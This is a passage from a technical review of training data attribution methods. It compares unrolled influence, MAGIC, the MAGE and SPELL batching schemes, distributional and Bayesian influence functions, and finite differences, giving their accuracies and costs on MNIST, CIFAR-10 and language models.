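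| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

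Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but at the highest learning rates three of the four correlations stayed below 0.3. Rounding and hardware effects were small. Most of the remaining error was in the predicted change of the parameters. Deng and colleagues attribute this error to the straight-line approximation, but their measurement would also include any error in the Hessians used at each step.

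The error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the removal. For removals close to the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on MNIST. This agrees with Schioppa and colleagues' results and affects how far ahead to look when choosing training data. In a test on MNIST, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

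Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, and their correlations are not comparable with its scores. They measured the effect of leaving one example out of a single step, while the MAGIC experiments removed at least 1% of the data from the whole run and used smoother training procedures.

### Fewer backward passes for many test examples

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every test example, and each pass takes 3 to 5 times as long as training. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by combining test examples. The backward pass is linear in q, so starting it from a weighted sum of test gradients gives the sum of their influences with the same weights. After each backward pass, a forward pass measures how much each test example has in common with the result.

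They propose two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE aims to reproduce the full table of influences as closely as possible. SPELL gives every test example equal importance and aims to predict the effects of removing data. With 500 CIFAR-10 test images and 1% of the training data removed, the results were:

| Method | Backward passes | Relative error in the influences | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
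| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 |

MAGE's error can be small while its LDS is low because test images with large influences dominate the total error, whereas LDS weights every test image equally. SPELL gets about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the backward passes. On the language model, SPELL scored 0.55 with 100 passes, and MAGIC scored 0.995.

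### Averaging over training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the trained model as a random draw and ask how removing an example changes the distribution of outcomes. They compare the distribution of a measurement, such as test loss, with and without the example. They can compare the two distributions by mean, by variance or by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

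These measures can identify different examples. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much more variable between runs. On MNIST, influence functions were used to choose images whose removal should reduce this variance, and retraining without them did reduce it.

To predict the new distribution without retraining, they train several models on all the data, then shift each one by −1/n times its own derivative. The derivative can come from unrolling or, under certain conditions, from the ordinary influence formula. They prove that the two derivatives agree in the limit of endless training, apart from movement along flat directions, if the run approaches a local minimum fast enough. The learning rates must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as with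 1, 1/2, 1/3, .... This theorem justifies their use of the pseudoinverse, so the earlier conditions on flat directions apply. On the concrete-strength data, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and it was higher for smaller learning rates.

Averaging over runs can turn jumps into a smooth response, but the derivatives of single runs may be a poor way to estimate the slope of that response. Suppose each run's test loss rises by 0.5 at some value of ε, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 across seeds. The average loss then has a slope of 5. If each rise has a width of 0.00001, only one run in 10,000 is partway through its rise at ε = 0. That run has a derivative of 50,000, and the others have a derivative of zero. Estimating the average slope to within about 1 would therefore take about 250,000 runs. With a finite difference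 of h = 0.02, a fifth of the shared-seed pairs include the rise, and about 100 pairs give the same precision.

### Replacing the inverse Hessian with a covariance

Bayesian influence functions also differentiate an average, but over a distribution defined by the loss. Give each parameter vector θ a probability proportional to exp(−nJ(θ)), so that models with a low training loss are more likely. Adding ε to the weight of z multiplies this probability by exp(−nεL(z, θ)), up to a constant. Differentiating the average test loss at ε = 0 then gives

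−n Cov[L(z, θ), T(θ)]

Here T(θ) is the test loss at θ. Kreer and colleagues omit the factor n because they define the weight on the sum of the losses. If the losses on z and on the test example tend to rise and fall together across these models, giving z more weight lowers the test loss.

For the quadratic loss μθ²/2 with L = θ, the variance of θ is 1/(nμ), so the average θ changes at a rate of −1/μ, which exactly matches the influence formula. The covariance also exists where that formula fails. For θ⁴/4 and n = 1,000, the rate is about −21, so removing one example should move the average θ by +0.021. This is accurate for the average, although the minimum moves by +0.1. For the double well, the rate is about −1,000, so the predicted change in the average is +1. The true change is +0.76, even though the global minimum can jump by 2.

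Sampling from the full distribution is not feasible for a deep network, so Kreer and colleagues add a penalty on the distance from the trained parameters, which plays the same role as damping. The covariance then describes models near one trained model rather than the range of models that training from scratch would produce. They draw samples by taking gradient steps with added random noise, recording the losses of the training and test examples along the way.

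In retraining tests with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method and EK-FAC had LDS values within each other's margin of error, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to difficulties with sampling. For the largest Pythia models, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 training sequences against 18 test examples, but the researchers did not check those scores by retraining.

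That speed comparison used 2,000 draws. Even if the draws were independent, the error in a correlation near zero would be about 0.02, so weaker correlations could not be reliably distinguished from zero. Successive draws from such a sampler are usually related, which makes the error larger. It is also unclear how to set the strength of the penalty and the amount of noise, which affect both how the influence is defined and how accurately it is estimated.

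### Cost and failure compared with finite differences

The table compares the methods for m training examples and k test examples.

| Method | Main cost | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Forward finite difference | m + 1 training runs per seed | Noise at small steps, bends in the response at large ones |
| Unrolling forwards | m derivative vectors carried through training | Steep or irregular response to the weight |
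| MAGIC | 3 to 5 times the cost of training, for each of k test examples | Irregular response, removal of too much data |
| SOURCE | An influence calculation at each of several checkpoints | Approximate Hessians, rapid change within a segment |
| Local Bayesian influence | Forward passes on m + k examples for every draw | Poor sampling, too few draws |

MAGIC needs the equivalent of 3 to 5 training runs to rank all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by their influence on one test image, while a forward finite difference needs 50,001 runs. To estimate the effect of one training image on all 10,000 test images, the finite difference needs two runs per seed, while MAGIC needs the equivalent of at least 30,000 runs.

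An exact derivative also avoids dividing training noise by a small step. But MAGIC requires a deterministic replay of the original run and an optimiser with smooth updates. A finite difference only requires training the model with a different weight, and it measures a real change in the loss even if the loss jumps between the two weights.
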